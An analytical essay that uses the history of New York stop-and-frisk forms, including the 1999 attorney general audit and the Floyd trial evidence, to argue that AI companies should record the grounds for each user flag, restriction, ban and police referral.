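# Stop-and-frisk reports as a model for recording why AI companies flag, restrict and ban users

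## What a stop report is for, and the proposal to copy it for AI

A stop report is the form a New York City police officer must complete after detaining someone on suspicion of a crime. The officer writes down the grounds for the stop, and a supervisor reviews them. Courts and researchers have used millions of these forms to examine how the New York Police Department (NYPD) uses its power to stop people. Companies that run AI chatbots also act against individuals on suspicion. They flag conversations that look dangerous or against the rules, restrict or close accounts, and occasionally report a user to the police. Should these companies record their grounds each time they act against a user, and what could anyone learn from those records?

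### Suspicion and the New York ladder

The power to stop comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Terry v. Ohio* (1968). A Cleveland detective, Martin McFadden, saw John Terry and another man repeatedly walk past a shop window and peer in. He suspected they were planning a robbery, patted them down and found revolvers. The Fourth Amendment to the U.S. Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, and an arrest requires probable cause, roughly a fair basis for believing that the person has committed a crime. McFadden lacked probable cause, but the Court upheld his conduct and set a lower standard, reasonable suspicion, for a brief detention, now called a Terry stop. *Police Practices and Civil Rights in New York City*, a report by the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights, explains that the officer must be able to point to "specific and articulable facts", not just a hunch. A frisk, a pat-down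 of the outer clothing for weapons, also requires reasonable suspicion that the person is armed and dangerous.

"Articulable" is the important word for record-keeping. An officer who cannot put the reason into words does not have a lawful one.

New York law divides police street encounters into more levels than federal law does. The levels come from the New York Court of Appeals' decision in *People v De Bour* (1976). Shortly after midnight on 15 October 1972, Officer Kenneth Steck and his partner were walking a beat in Brooklyn when Louis De Bour, who was alone, crossed the street 30 or 40 feet ahead of them. They crossed too and asked what he was doing in the neighborhood. Although De Bour had given no sign of any crime, the court held that the officers could ask, because the hour, the area's drug trade and his conspicuous crossing gave them an objective, credible reason to approach. Police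 call this Level 1, a request for information, and De Bour could have refused to answer and walked on.

Suppose instead that De Bour had given contradictory answers, enough for the officers to begin to suspect him of a crime. The NYPD (2022) patrol guide, in a procedure dated June 2021, calls this "founded suspicion" and places it at Level 2. The officers may ask accusing questions and request his consent to a search, but he is still free to leave. If he runs, the encounter rises to Level 3, the Terry stop. The officers may then chase him, use reasonable force to hold him, and question him for as long as it takes to confirm or dispel the suspicion. If they reasonably suspect he has a weapon, they may frisk him, and finding an illegal gun would give them probable cause for an arrest, the highest level.

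The actual encounter was quicker. Steck noticed a bulge at De Bour's waist, asked him to unzip his jacket, and saw a revolver. The New York Court of Appeals upheld De Bour's conviction. In the same opinion, it excluded from evidence a gun that other officers had found on Milton La Pene in a Queens bar. An anonymous caller had reported a Black man in a red shirt with a gun. Four officers went in, ordered the first man who fitted the description to freeze, and frisked him without asking a question. The court judged the officers on what they knew before the frisk, because police cannot justify a stop by what it turns up.

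Much of a written record's value comes from that rule, because someone has to establish later what the officer knew beforehand. Under the 2021 procedure, the officer had to complete a stop report for each person stopped at Level 3 before the end of the shift, including a narrative of the facts in the officer's own words. Levels 1 and 2 did not require a report. The NYPD explains on its *Police Encounters* page how people who were stopped can request a copy, and promises to send the report or a reply within ten business days.

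### From flag to ban

An AI company also acts against a user in steps. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, described its steps as of April 2026 in *Our commitment to community safety*.

Software first examines what users write and do, using classifiers (programs that sort text into categories), reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known material. These systems flag a conversation or account when they mark it as a possible violation or danger. The Star's *When chatbots are used to plan violence* (2026) reports an October 2025 interview in which a member of OpenAI's investigations team said that alerts arrive in a channel called AutoInvestigator on the company's internal messaging platform, from a user base of 800 million people a week.

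Trained staff then assess the flagged exchange alongside the surrounding conversation and the user's behavior over time because, as OpenAI acknowledges, software may pick up a signal without capturing intent. For example, a novelist can type the same sentence as someone planning an attack. Staff may dismiss the flag, give it low priority, send it on for more detailed review, or find a violation. If the violation is serious enough for a ban, the company aims to cut off access immediately, and it may also close the person's other accounts and try to stop new ones. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* page, updated in May 2026, also lists milder measures, such as warnings, limits on access and limits on sharing content. The user can appeal, and staff review the decision. A small subset of cases goes to a deeper investigation, and some of those end in a referral, in which the company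 gives information about the user to the police on its own initiative.

New York's rules for police encounters and OpenAI's process both escalate in steps, but OpenAI says less about what justifies each one. The court in *De Bour* tied each kind of police action to a degree of suspicion. OpenAI describes what its staff do after finding "a bannable offense", but doesn't state how sure they must be that one occurred. The first step also differs, because an officer needs some reason to approach a particular person, while OpenAI's software examines users whom nobody suspects of anything.

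Users may not learn the reasons, either. OpenAI says only that it "may notify you with details and reasons for our decision". Complaints about the industry suggest that many people want an explanation and don't get one. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a classification of AI harms drawn from social media commentary, has a category for account bans without a clear justification or human review, in which people lose their subscriptions and conversation histories. Such complaints are one-sided, and a user banned for good cause also has reason to post one. But without a record, an outsider cannot tell that user from one banned by mistake.

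### The proposal

The proposal is for AI companies to treat each intervention against a user as New York treats a Level 3 stop. An intervention is any warning, restriction, suspension, ban or referral that follows a flag. For each one, the company would record what it did, the evidence it relied on, the rule it applied and who made the decision. Someone who took no part in those decisions would then check a sample of the records.

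No published work appears to have proposed the stop report as a model for AI companies' records, so the analogy still needs testing and has no body of argument behind it yet. Two related works draw on other fields. De Mello Barreto (2025), in *Balancing Safety and Privacy*, suggests that the law might require AI providers to keep certain records of user interactions, as it does for banks. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, examines what any record of a contestable decision must contain, and borrows mainly from administrative law, the law that governs decisions by public agencies. The police case adds half a century of experience with a form that officers complete in a hurry, about a decision they may later have to defend.

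### Three purposes of a record

People who ask for better records usually want more careful decisions, a way to check a particular case, or a view of the whole practice. A record can serve one of these purposes well and another badly.

The best evidence that keeping a record can make the decision-maker think comes from New York itself. On 5 March 2013 the NYPD's chief of patrol ordered officers to give their supervisors, after each shift, a written narrative of why they had made each stop. Jonathan Mummolo's *Modern Police Tactics, Police-Citizen Interactions, and the Prospects for Reform* compared stops before and after the order, using about 830,000 stops from 2008 to 2015 in which the officer suspected illegal possession of a weapon. Before the order, about 3.5 percent of these stops produced a weapon. This hit rate jumped by 1 to 5 percentage points on the day of the order, depending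 on the statistical model. Officers made up to 120 fewer stops a day, mostly giving up ones that would have found nothing, and did not find more weapons.

The case suggests that scrutiny from superiors, rather than writing reasons down, improved officers' judgment. Officers already had to note the particulars of each stop in their notebooks, but from 2013 a superior would routinely receive the notes. "They're really watching us now," one officer remembered thinking. Mummolo interviewed only six officers, and he found no evidence that the order closed the racial gaps in hit rates. Princeton University's *Police officers highly motivated by supervisor scrutiny* (2017) adds his caution that it is hard to determine how long the effect lasted. Still, a box for reasons that nobody reads will probably change little at an AI company. Where software makes the decision alone, no decision-maker can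 feel watched, so keeping a record can only make the people who build and adjust the system more careful.

Checking a single case requires more of the text. Brandes proposes that a reader who has only the record and the items it cites should be able to explain the decision, see its limits, work through it again, and challenge it. The record must also be true and give the grounds on which the decision-maker acted at the time. American courts already hold public agencies to a similar standard. They review the reasons an agency gave when it acted and distrust reasons it supplies later. A record can meet these requirements even if the decision was wrong, and reviewers need accurate records of wrong decisions. In the NYPD's review, a supervisor can approve a stop report as accurate and complete while marking on it that the officer lacked a sufficient basis for the stop.

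A false decision record can pass all four of the automatic checks that Brandes devised, because nothing inside a document proves that its author is honest. A reviewer needs outside evidence. In *De Bour*, for example, Officer Steck testified that he saw the gun after asking De Bour to open his jacket. The dissenting judge, Jacob Fuchsberg, pointed out that according to Steck's own notebook, from the time of the arrest, the jacket was already open and the gun was in plain view. The conflict between the two accounts was enough to raise a doubt but not to settle it. An AI company is in a better position because it usually has the conversation itself, so a reviewer can compare the stated grounds with what the user typed.

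Records also serve the separate purpose of revealing patterns, which no single record can show. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights observed that an officer can nearly always name a reason for a stop that has nothing to do with race, so discrimination may become visible only across many cases. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) makes the same distinction for online moderation. It treats the review of individual judgments and the auditing of the whole system as separate stages, with auditors checking whether judgments are consistent over time and free of discrimination. Records used to find patterns must share the same categories throughout, because narratives are hard to count. They must also exist for nearly every event, because a stop that left no form is missing from every total.

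Keeping records for accountability can also lead people to distort them. Brandes cites a survey of 100 practitioners by Chappidi and colleagues on this kind of record-keeping. Most of those who noticed a change in their organization said it was positive, but some described colleagues who adjusted the timing or content of records, chose flattering categories for events, or falsified entries.

### A company is not the police

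The obvious objection to the analogy is that police officers can hold a person by force and the Constitution limits them because they act for the state, while a company that closes an account is enforcing a contract. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) explains that the Fourth Amendment restrains searches and seizures by the government. As of May 2026, federal courts had apparently not decided whether users have a constitutional privacy interest in their chatbot histories, even against the police. Federal statute restricts a provider's access to its users' communications, but de Mello Barreto lists broad exceptions, including the consent that companies seek through their privacy policies. OpenAI doesn't need reasonable suspicion to read a flagged conversation, and a banned user can switch to a competitor.

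All this is correct, and it rules out a version of the proposal that gives users a constitutional right to reasons. But the Constitution doesn't require the police form either. The Fourth Amendment requires officers to have grounds for a stop, but not to record them. According to the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights, no law required New York officers to record their stops in the late 1990s, and the department had adopted the form voluntarily to protect both the police and the public. A company could also adopt such a form without waiting for a law to require it.

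A legislature could also require such records. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 made private banks keep records of their customers' identities and transactions and report any transactions above set amounts, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in 1974. Federal law also requires online providers to report child sexual abuse material they detect. De Mello Barreto draws on both laws for AI. They show that a statute can require private firms to keep records, but the records describe what the customer did, not why the bank acted against the customer. A closer precedent is Article 17 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires hosting services to give users a statement of reasons when they restrict content or accounts.

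Either kind of statute has drawbacks. De Mello Barreto warns that a company that must report whatever it finds may choose to look for less. Similarly, a company that must justify every ban might prefer less visible measures that it does not have to justify. The records would also be sensitive. People tell chatbots things they would not tell a bank, and a file explaining why someone looked dangerous can harm that person even if the suspicion was baseless.

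The objection also holds for the standard that reviewers would apply. A supervisor or judge checks a stop report against reasonable suspicion, a public standard that the police did not write and cannot change. A reviewer of AI bans would mostly check them against the company's own usage policies. The reviewer could find that staff had misapplied a rule or had no evidence for what they wrote. But the company would still decide whether the rule was fair and whether it required enough certainty before someone lost an account, unless a legislature set a standard.

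## The police form and its first outside audit, 1971 to 2003

### From police rule to legal duty

The stop report began as an internal police rule. New York's legislature gave officers the power to stop and frisk in 1964, four years before *Terry*, in a statute that the prosecutor Richard Kuh reprinted in *Reflections on New York's Stop-and-Frisk Law and its Claimed Unconstitutionality* (1965). An officer could stop anyone he "reasonably suspects" of a felony or certain lesser crimes, demand a name, an address and an explanation, and search for a weapon if he suspected he was in danger. The statute did not require him to record the stop, and neither did Section 140.50 of the Criminal Procedure Law, which replaced it on 1 September 1971.

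The New York City Bar Association's *Report on the NYPD's Stop-and-Frisk Policy* says the form, the UF-250, was created alongside the 1971 law. The NYPD told the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights that the form had been mandatory since 1964, but the Commission could find no written reference to it before 1986. Police academy memos from the 1960s, which Segal (2012) quotes in *All of the Mysticism of Police Expertise*, support the department's account. Officers who used force to make a stop, or who frisked or searched someone, were to inform the desk lieutenant "immediately" and fill out a U.F. 250. Supervisors were then to "hold a critique" with them.

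Administrators had high hopes for the form. Manhattan's district attorney told the Supreme Court that its detail alone would remind officers to use the power with care. Patrol officers were less keen. Fyfe (1998), in *Terry*, recalled from his own years in the NYPD that street officers thought the 1964 law only authorized what they already did, so the main change was the paperwork. Within two years, officers were filing fewer forms each month, and administrators could not tell whether they were making fewer stops or ignoring the form. A legal scholar of the time found the records "so defective" that he refused to reproduce them.

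An internal rule was also easy to disown. The department had issued guidelines on conducting stops along with the reporting duty, and in *People v. Peters* (1966) the defense cited them to show that an officer had acted unreasonably. The prosecution answered that the guidelines were "simply a suggestion". An AI company could likewise call a record-keeping policy it wrote itself a suggestion.

In February 1999, four officers of the NYPD's Street Crime Unit, a plainclothes squad that searched for illegal guns, fired 41 shots at Amadou Diallo, an unarmed Black man, and killed him at the entrance to his home. Allegations of racial profiling by the unit followed. In 2001 the City Council required the NYPD by law to send it detailed information about stops, according to the New York Civil Liberties Union's *Stop-and-Frisk During the Bloomberg Administration (2002-2013)* (2014). The department could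 hardly comply without collecting that information from its officers, so the stop form, which it had once been free to abandon, now helped it meet a legal obligation.

The settlement of a lawsuit required the NYPD to check the forms. The Center for Constitutional Rights, a legal advocacy group, brought *Daniels v. City of New York* in 1999. The case settled in 2003 according to the group's report, *Stop and Frisk*, or in 2002 according to the City Bar. By the City Bar's account, the NYPD had to adopt a written policy against racial profiling and audit both the officers who made stops and their supervisors, to establish whether the stops rested on reasonable suspicion and whether officers were documenting them.

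### What the form asked

During the 1990s the patrol guide required an officer to fill out a form for a stop only if the officer used force to make the stop, frisked or searched the person, or made an arrest, or if the person refused to give a name. An officer who suspected a man of trying car doors could order him to wait, question him for ten minutes, take his name and let him go without filling out a form, even though this was a Terry stop. In January 2001 the department introduced a new form and required officers to report a broader range of encounters.

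The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights lists most of the entries on the 1990s form. The Civilian Complaint Review Board, the city agency that investigates complaints against officers, adds a few more in its *Street Stop Encounter Report* (2001).

| Entry on the form | Use to a reviewer |
|---|---|
| Date, time, place and precinct | Match the stop with a complaint or a radio call |
| Name, address, age, sex, race and description | Trace the person and compare groups |
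| Suspected crime | See whether the reasons fit the crime |
| Factors behind the suspicion | Judge whether they justified a stop |
| Length of the stop | Judge whether the officer held the person too long |
| Frisk, search, arrest and contraband found | Count how often the suspicion proved right |
| Remarks by the person stopped | Compare them with the officer's account |
| Officer's name, shield number and command | Find the decision-maker |
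| Supervisor's signature | Find who accepted the report |

Neither agency's list includes a separate entry for the reasons behind a frisk. This gap matters because an officer may have good reason to suspect someone of selling stolen phones without any reason to think he is armed.

The original form had a narrative section for the basis of the stop. According to the City Bar, the *Daniels* settlement replaced it with boxes to tick, including "Fits Description", "Furtive Movements" and "Suspicious Bulge/Object", and required a digital database of stops. Ticked boxes are easy to count, but a tick beside "Furtive Movements" doesn't record what the person did. The department restored a narrative only after a federal trial that drew on millions of the forms.

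### Whom the police stopped

The first large outside audit used the older forms, on which officers wrote out their reasons. Eliot Spitzer, New York's attorney general, opened it in March 1999, a month after Diallo's death. His office obtained about 175,000 forms covering 1998 and the first three months of 1999. Police staff typed them into computers over the spring and summer, and researchers at Columbia University helped analyze them. The Civilian Complaint Review Board notes that 27.5 percent of the forms described encounters that officers had chosen to report, though the rule did not require it.

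The New York Attorney General's Office published the results in *New York City Police Department's "Stop & Frisk" Practices* (1999). Black people made up 25.6 percent of the city's population and 50.6 percent of those stopped. For Hispanic people the figures were 23.7 and 33.0 percent, and for white people 43.4 and 12.9 percent. One stop in nine led to an arrest.

Population figures alone cannot show discrimination, because police do not send officers evenly across a city or choose people at random. The police commissioner, Howard Safir, made this point in his reply. He said that the race of the people stopped closely matched victims' descriptions of violent criminals, and that these descriptions were the primary basis for stops. The audit had already allowed for differences in crime rates. *Report Shows Who Cops Stop* (Newsday, 1999) reports that, after this adjustment, police still stopped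 Black people 23 percent more often than white people, and Hispanic people 39 percent more often. Only 30 percent of stops relied on a victim's description. *New York Attorney General's Report Confirms Bias Policing Practices* (ACLU press release, 1999) gives 36 percent instead of 39 for Hispanic people. It adds that even in precincts where 90 percent of residents were white, more than half of those stopped were people of color.

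These comparisons seriously weaken Safir's explanation, but they do not show why any particular officer made a stop, and they depend on how well the crime figures represent the people officers had reason to suspect. Still, the police had made a factual claim about why they stopped people, and others could use the forms to test it.

The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights had less information when it examined the 1998 data. It found a similar racial breakdown, with Black people accounting for 52.3 percent of the forms, and concluded that the data "strongly suggest" some role for racial profiling. But it mostly compared stops with the resident population, and the computerized files it received omitted the officers' reasons for each stop and left many arrest fields blank. The NYPD objected that the Commission had ignored what crime victims reported. The Commission answered that the department had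 not supplied the information needed to check whether victims' descriptions had led to the stops. An AI company could limit an outside auditor in the same way by releasing the number of its bans but withholding the reasons.

The two sides could not agree on how many forms there were. The NYPD's records division counted 114,825 for 1998 in a memorandum, while the department's database held 147,787, or 138,872 without duplicates. The Street Crime Unit said it had filed 27,061 that year, but the department later put the figure at 15,324.

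### The missing forms

All these figures cover only the stops that officers chose to write up. In 1997 Safir made filing the form an enforced priority, and the annual total rose from 56,353 in 1996 to 85,768. The Street Crime Unit also grew by 300 officers under a strategy announced that year. The totals don't show how much of the rise came from extra stops and how much from better paperwork.

Officers' guesses about how often they filled out the form varied widely. Some told the attorney general's investigators that they and their colleagues documented one stop in three, and others said one in five. Lieutenant Eric Adams told the Commission it was one in thirty. The NYPD said no evidence supported his figure.

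The Civilian Complaint Review Board got a firmer number by starting from complaints instead of forms. It examined 515 fully investigated complaints about street stops in which it had identified an officer. The rule required a form in 463 of them, usually because the officer had made an arrest or admitted to a frisk, a search or the use of force. In 252 of those 463 cases, or 54 percent, the Board counted the form as missing because the officer did not produce it or the department could not find it.

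Stops that lead to complaints are not typical, so this rate of missing forms may not hold for the whole city. It could be too low, because every stop in the Board's sample led to a complaint, and officers told the attorney general's investigators that they were more likely to file a form when they expected the person to complain.

Officers were also less likely to file the form when they made an arrest. They had filed it in only 34 of the 168 cases that ended in an arrest, compared with about 60 percent of the cases without an arrest in which the rule required it. A former supervisor told the attorney general's office that officers skipped the form because an arrest already generated plenty of paperwork, and a stop report would only give defense lawyers another document to question them about at trial. If officers behaved the same way across the city, the audit's figure of one arrest in nine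 stops was too low, because the forms disproportionately left out stops that ended in an arrest. Missing records can therefore make a practice look better or worse, depending on which events people leave out.

### Judging the written reasons

The attorney general's staff also read a sample of the forms to decide whether the facts in them met the legal standard of reasonable suspicion. They judged the facts sufficient in 61.1 percent of the forms and insufficient in 15.4 percent. The other 23.5 percent contained too little information to decide. The official abstract gives the sample size as 15,000 forms. Newsday reported 10,000, from eight precincts, and its approximate counts of 1,500 insufficient forms and 2,500 unclear ones roughly match those percentages for the smaller sample size.

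Here are two invented entries, both for a suspected burglary. The first reads: "11:40 p.m. Radio call of a man in a green jacket on the fire escape of 210 Elm Street. Two minutes later I saw a man in a green jacket leave the alley behind 210 carrying a crowbar. He saw our car and turned back." The second reads: "Male acting suspiciously in high-crime area."

A reader can test much of the first entry from the text alone. The facts concern the suspected crime, they point to this man in particular, and the officer knew them before the stop. Together they would probably satisfy a court. The entry also names things that other records could confirm, such as the radio call. But the reader cannot tell whether the officer really saw a crowbar. Safir acknowledged this limit when he told the City Council that there was "no foolproof way to conduct a paper audit", since the officer who made the stop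 also wrote the form.

The reader cannot test the second entry, because "acting suspiciously" is the officer's conclusion and the entry omits the behavior that led to it. Both entries could describe the same man on the same night, so an unclear form does not prove a bad stop. An unclear form also differs from one that fails, meaning that its facts are clear but do not justify the stop. A form saying only that the man was standing in a neighborhood known for drug use would fail, because the Supreme Court held in *Brown v. Texas* (1979) that presence in such a place does not justify a stop.

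The share of sampled stops that lacked a sufficient basis was somewhere between 15.4 percent, if every unclear form had a good reason behind it, and 38.9 percent, if none did. An auditor who set the unclear forms aside would report that four out of five of the remaining stops met the standard, and officers could raise that share by writing less whenever their reasons were weak.

Newsday reports that almost one in four of the Street Crime Unit's forms lacked a sufficient legal basis. Jeffrey Fagan, who carried out the statistical analysis for the attorney general, and his colleague Davies write in *Street Stops and Broken Windows* that stops of minority citizens more often failed the *Terry* standard. That result is harder to explain by crime rates than the racial totals are, because a high crime rate might explain why officers stop more people in a neighborhood, but it does not excuse them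 from having a reason for each stop.

The 23.5 percent should therefore be reported as a separate kind of failure. The form called for the factors behind the suspicion and had a space for a supervisor to sign, but the officer did not supply those factors. An auditor can establish this without knowing what happened on the street. Likewise, if an AI company recorded a ban only as a "policy violation", its auditor could report that staff had failed to state their grounds before anyone decided whether the user deserved the ban.

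## Floyd v. City of New York: millions of forms as evidence

In January 2008 David Floyd and three other men sued New York City over the way its police stopped people. The case became a class action for Black and Hispanic people whom officers had stopped, and a federal court heard it without a jury over nine weeks in spring 2013. On 12 August Judge Shira Scheindlin (2013) ruled in *Floyd et al v. The City of New York et al* that the police had violated the Fourth Amendment by stopping people without reasonable suspicion, and the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection by choosing whom to stop partly by race. Much of her evidence came from the police department's own forms.

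An American city is liable for its own policies and customs, not for everything its employees do. The plaintiffs therefore had to show that unlawful stops were common enough to amount to a custom, or that senior officials had known of the problem and done nothing. Testimony about nineteen stops took weeks, and the judge wrote that trying all 4.4 million would take "multiple lifetimes of many judges". For the rest she relied on the UF-250 forms, which she called the best available source but highly flawed.

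### Four million forms

The forms covered January 2004 to June 2012. The city counted 4,431,414 of them and the plaintiffs 4,430,140, a far smaller gap than between the 1998 totals. The annual number of forms rose from 314,000 in 2004 to 686,000 in 2011, although crime was falling. Scheindlin attributed the growth to senior officers pressing commanders for more stops at weekly meetings, and commanders pressing everyone below them.

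Black people made up 52 percent of those stopped and roughly 23 percent of the city's population in 2010. The corresponding figures were 31 and roughly 29 percent for Hispanic people, and 10 and roughly 33 percent for white people. Officers frisked someone in just over half of all stops, about 2.3 million times, and found a weapon in 1.5 percent of those frisks. In 88 percent of stops, the officer neither arrested the person nor issued a summons. The city's experts accepted these figures but disputed what they meant.

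By this time the form consisted mainly of boxes. Officers ticked the circumstances that had led to the stop on the front and additional factors on the back. "Now it's easy," one supervisor said in a recording used at the trial. "You just check a couple boxes off." The opinion dates this version of the form to November 2002 and the signing of the *Daniels* settlement to September 2003, so the City Bar seems to be wrong that the settlement introduced the boxes.

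Officers were supposed to write the details of each stop in their memo books. For a decade, every patrol borough in the city failed the department's annual check of those entries, so the checkboxes on the stop form were often the only account of an officer's reasons.

### How Fagan sorted the stops

Jeffrey Fagan, who had analyzed the forms for the attorney general in 1999, now worked for the plaintiffs. He assumed that officers had filled out every form accurately and completely, and asked whether the ticked boxes were enough to establish reasonable suspicion.

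He treated three boxes on the front of the form as enough to justify a stop by themselves. These were for actions that suggested casing a victim or a place, dealing drugs, or committing a violent crime. Six other boxes on the front could contribute to suspicion but usually could not justify a stop alone: "Furtive Movements", "Fits Description", "Suspicious Bulge", acting as a lookout, carrying an object used in crime, and wearing clothes or a disguise used in crime. The back of the form listed further factors, such as the time of day and "High Crime Area", the lawyers' shorthand for a longer label about reported offenses nearby.

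Fagan called a stop apparently unjustified if the officer had ticked only one box, and that box was either one of the six weaker ones or one on the back of the form. He called a stop "ungeneralizable" if the form held too little information to decide, including when the officer had ticked only "Other".

| Boxes ticked | Fagan's classification |
|---|---|
| Casing | Apparently justified |
| Furtive Movements | Apparently unjustified |
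| High Crime Area | Apparently unjustified |
| Other | Ungeneralizable |
| Furtive Movements and High Crime Area | Not counted as unjustified |
| Furtive Movements and Suspicious Bulge | Not counted as unjustified |

The last two rows show how lenient the test was. An officer who saw a fidgety man with something in his pocket might have had grounds to stop him, but the object could also have been a phone. Fagan always gave the officer the benefit of the doubt in such cases.

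Even so, Fagan classed 219,814 stops as apparently unjustified, or 6.4 percent of the 3,448,873 stops that officers had begun on their own initiative, without a radio call. A second count, which ignored what officers had written beside "Other", came to about 198,000. Scheindlin found that officers had made at least 200,000 stops without reasonable suspicion, and described Fagan's result as "a very rough minimum".

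### Why she thought the real number was higher

The coding could be wrong in either direction. If an officer had an excellent reason for a stop but, in a hurry, ticked only one weak box, the stop would be counted among the 200,000. But Scheindlin thought the main flaws in the data all led to unlawful stops being undercounted.

Officers filed no form for some stops. On an August evening in 2008, Leroy Downs, a drug counselor, was standing outside his house on Staten Island, talking on his phone and holding the mouthpiece of his headset. Two plainclothes officers told him it looked as if he was smoking marijuana. They pushed him against a fence, emptied his pockets and searched his wallet, and found keys and a bag of cookies. They filed no UF-250 and later swore they did not remember him. Downs could identify them only because he walked to the police station, saw them there and noted their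 license plate. The department took five vacation days from each officer for failing to make a memo-book entry, but disciplined neither for the missing form.

No officer testified about seven of the nineteen stops at trial, mostly because nobody could identify who had made them. The judge refused to reject all such claims automatically, because that would reward officers for leaving no record of their worst stops. Counting unrecorded stops could only raise the number of unlawful stops, but it might not raise their share of the total. If officers still skipped the form after arrests, as they had in the 1990s, many of the unrecorded stops were probably lawful.

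Where a form did exist, the officer had written it alone after the stop, and the reasons he recorded could change, as they did in Devin Almonor's case. In March 2010, after nine emergency calls about some forty youths fighting in the street, Officer Brian Dennis and a sergeant came upon Almonor, who was thirteen and walking home. They pushed him onto the hood of their car, handcuffed him and frisked him, and found a phone and a few dollars. Dennis filled out a form by hand and ticked "Fits Description" and "Furtive Movements". The next morning he completed a computerized version and added a suspicious bulge, though he testified at trial that he had not seen one.

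Almonor's lawyers could expose the discrepancy because both versions of the form survived and Dennis had to answer questions under oath. Someone who read only the second form would have had no reason to doubt the reported bulge. The bulge would not have changed Fagan's count either, because the two boxes ticked on the first form already kept the stop out of his unjustified category.

The boxes on the form could cover almost any behavior. Officer Christopher Moran testified that a furtive movement might include changing direction, "walking a certain way", looking over one's shoulder, getting a little nervous, or stuttering. The police academy's guide was similarly broad, telling recruits that "strange, suspicious, or evasive behavior" might be enough. From 2004 to 2009, officers ticked "Furtive Movements" on 42 percent of forms for stops without a radio call, and in 2009 on nearly 60 percent.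 In the later years of the data, they ticked it on 48 percent of forms for Black people and 40 percent for white people. The judge saw no evidence that Black people's movements were objectively more furtive, and suggested that unconscious bias could help explain the gap.

"High Crime Area" should have been easier to verify, because the department knew where crime was high. One officer testified that his whole precinct counted as a high crime area. Another described a crime pattern that covered all of Queens, a borough of more than two million people. Officers ticked the box at about 55 percent of stops whether the neighborhood had a lot of crime or very little. The city reasonably replied that one building in a quiet district can have a serious problem. But a few such buildings could not produce nearly the same rate everywhere, and officers more likely ticked the box out of habit. Both boxes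 were also poor predictors, since stops were less likely to end in arrest when officers ticked them.

The forms also became less informative about the suspected crime. Officers failed to name a specific crime on 1 percent of forms in 2004 and on 36 percent in 2009, including forms on which they wrote only "felony" or "misd". A reviewer cannot check whether the reasons for a stop fit the suspected crime if the form doesn't name one.

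### Stock justifications

Officer Edgar Gonzalez was among the four officers who filed the most forms in the third quarter of 2009. On 99 percent of his 134 forms he ticked the same four boxes: "Fits Description", casing, "High Crime Area" and "Time of Day". Officer Kha Dang, another of the four, ticked an average of 4.2 boxes per form. He marked both the area and the time of day on three quarters of his forms, although his stops were scattered across many places and hours. Gonzalez's repetition makes his forms hard to believe, but because Fagan treated casing as sufficient by itself, nearly all of Gonzalez's stops would have counted as apparently justified.

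Fagan and Geller (2015) studied this repetition in *Following the Script*, using the same 4.4 million stops. They looked for recurring combinations of reasons and found that the patterns became clearer and more refined over time, and that they differed by the suspect's race and the type of neighborhood. They concluded that officers had come to share "scripts", ready-made accounts of suspicion that would satisfy a reviewer. In their view, a script defeats the requirement in *Terry* that an officer have a reason for stopping that particular person.

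Similar forms do not always mean that officers invented their reasons. Officers sent to deal with a run of burglaries will see similar behavior in similar places, and may honestly describe it the same way. But honest repetition would not explain Dennis's second form, or a "High Crime Area" rate that hardly changed with the level of crime. Fagan had been the plaintiffs' expert, so the article does not independently confirm his testimony.

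Fagan and Geller trace the scripts to two demands on officers. Supervisors wanted a steady flow of stops and threatened officers who made too few. Officers also had to record a reason for each stop, and courts had been accepting a wider range of reasons. In *Illinois v. Wardlow* (2000), for instance, the Supreme Court let officers give some weight to a person's presence in a high-crime area. A former New York officer who later studied under Fagan and Geller complained that "we are trained how to make stops, not when to make them".

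The department's reviews encouraged the habit. Its auditors checked whether the officer had ticked at least one box for the circumstances of the stop. Inspector Mary Cronin, who commanded the auditing division, testified that a form with only "furtive movements" ticked would pass, even if the suspected crime was trespass. Sergeants mostly looked for blank fields. Scheindlin pointed out that nobody had searched the database for officers who always ticked the same boxes or who stopped almost only Black and Hispanic people, though a computer could have found them easily. The supervisor who reviewed Gonzalez's forms did not know that Gonzalez was one of the officers who made the most stops in the department.

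### The city's defense

The city argued that Fagan's own figures showed the police had no custom of making unlawful stops, since only 6 percent of stops appeared unjustified from the forms. It added that even 18 percent (nearly 800,000 stops) would not necessarily amount to a widespread pattern. The judge did not accept 6 percent as the true rate, and held that 200,000 wrongful stops were a serious harm in any case.

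The city also conceded that a UF-250 alone often contained too little information to show whether a stop was lawful. This was a reasonable objection to finding officers at fault based only on the boxes they ticked, but it was awkward for the police to make because the department had chosen the form, had no better record of most stops, and told the court that its systems needed minor adjustments at most. Scheindlin blamed the gaps in Fagan's analysis on the department's record-keeping and counted them against the city.

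Dennis Smith, a political scientist who studied police effectiveness, and Robert Purtell, a finance professor with statistical training, testified as experts for the city. They complained that Fagan had ignored a steady improvement. The share of stops he classed as apparently unjustified did fall, from 6.45 percent in 2004 to 2009 to 4.43 percent in the following two and a half years. But between 2004 and 2009 the average number of boxes ticked had risen from 1.01 to 1.47 on the front of the form and from 1.53 to 1.93 on the back. Fagan's test caught only forms with a single tick, so an officer could pass it by ticking one more box. The judge thought officers might simply have learned to fill out the form better, and it is impossible to tell from the data whether that or better policing explains the fall.

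The experts disagreed most about race. Judging whether the police stopped too many Black and Hispanic people requires a benchmark, an estimate of whom they would have stopped without bias. Smith and Purtell used the race of criminal suspects, mainly as described by victims. About 83 percent of known suspects were Black or Hispanic, as were 87 percent of the people stopped in 2011 and 2012, so by this benchmark the police looked roughly neutral. Fagan used each area's population and also its crime rate, because places with more crime had more officers.

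Scheindlin chose Fagan's comparison. She saw no reason to expect innocent people to have the same racial makeup as criminal suspects, so the city's comparison would make sense only if the people stopped were criminals or matched a specific suspect. Officers had let nearly nine in ten go without an arrest or a summons, and only 13 percent of stops were based on a suspect's description. Smith answered that some of those released might have been about to commit a crime that the stop prevented. At trial, the city could not identify a single stop that had prevented a crime and was based on lawful suspicion but gave no grounds for an arrest. The suspect data were also incomplete, because even after adding arrest records, the experts knew the offender's race in only about 63 percent of crimes.

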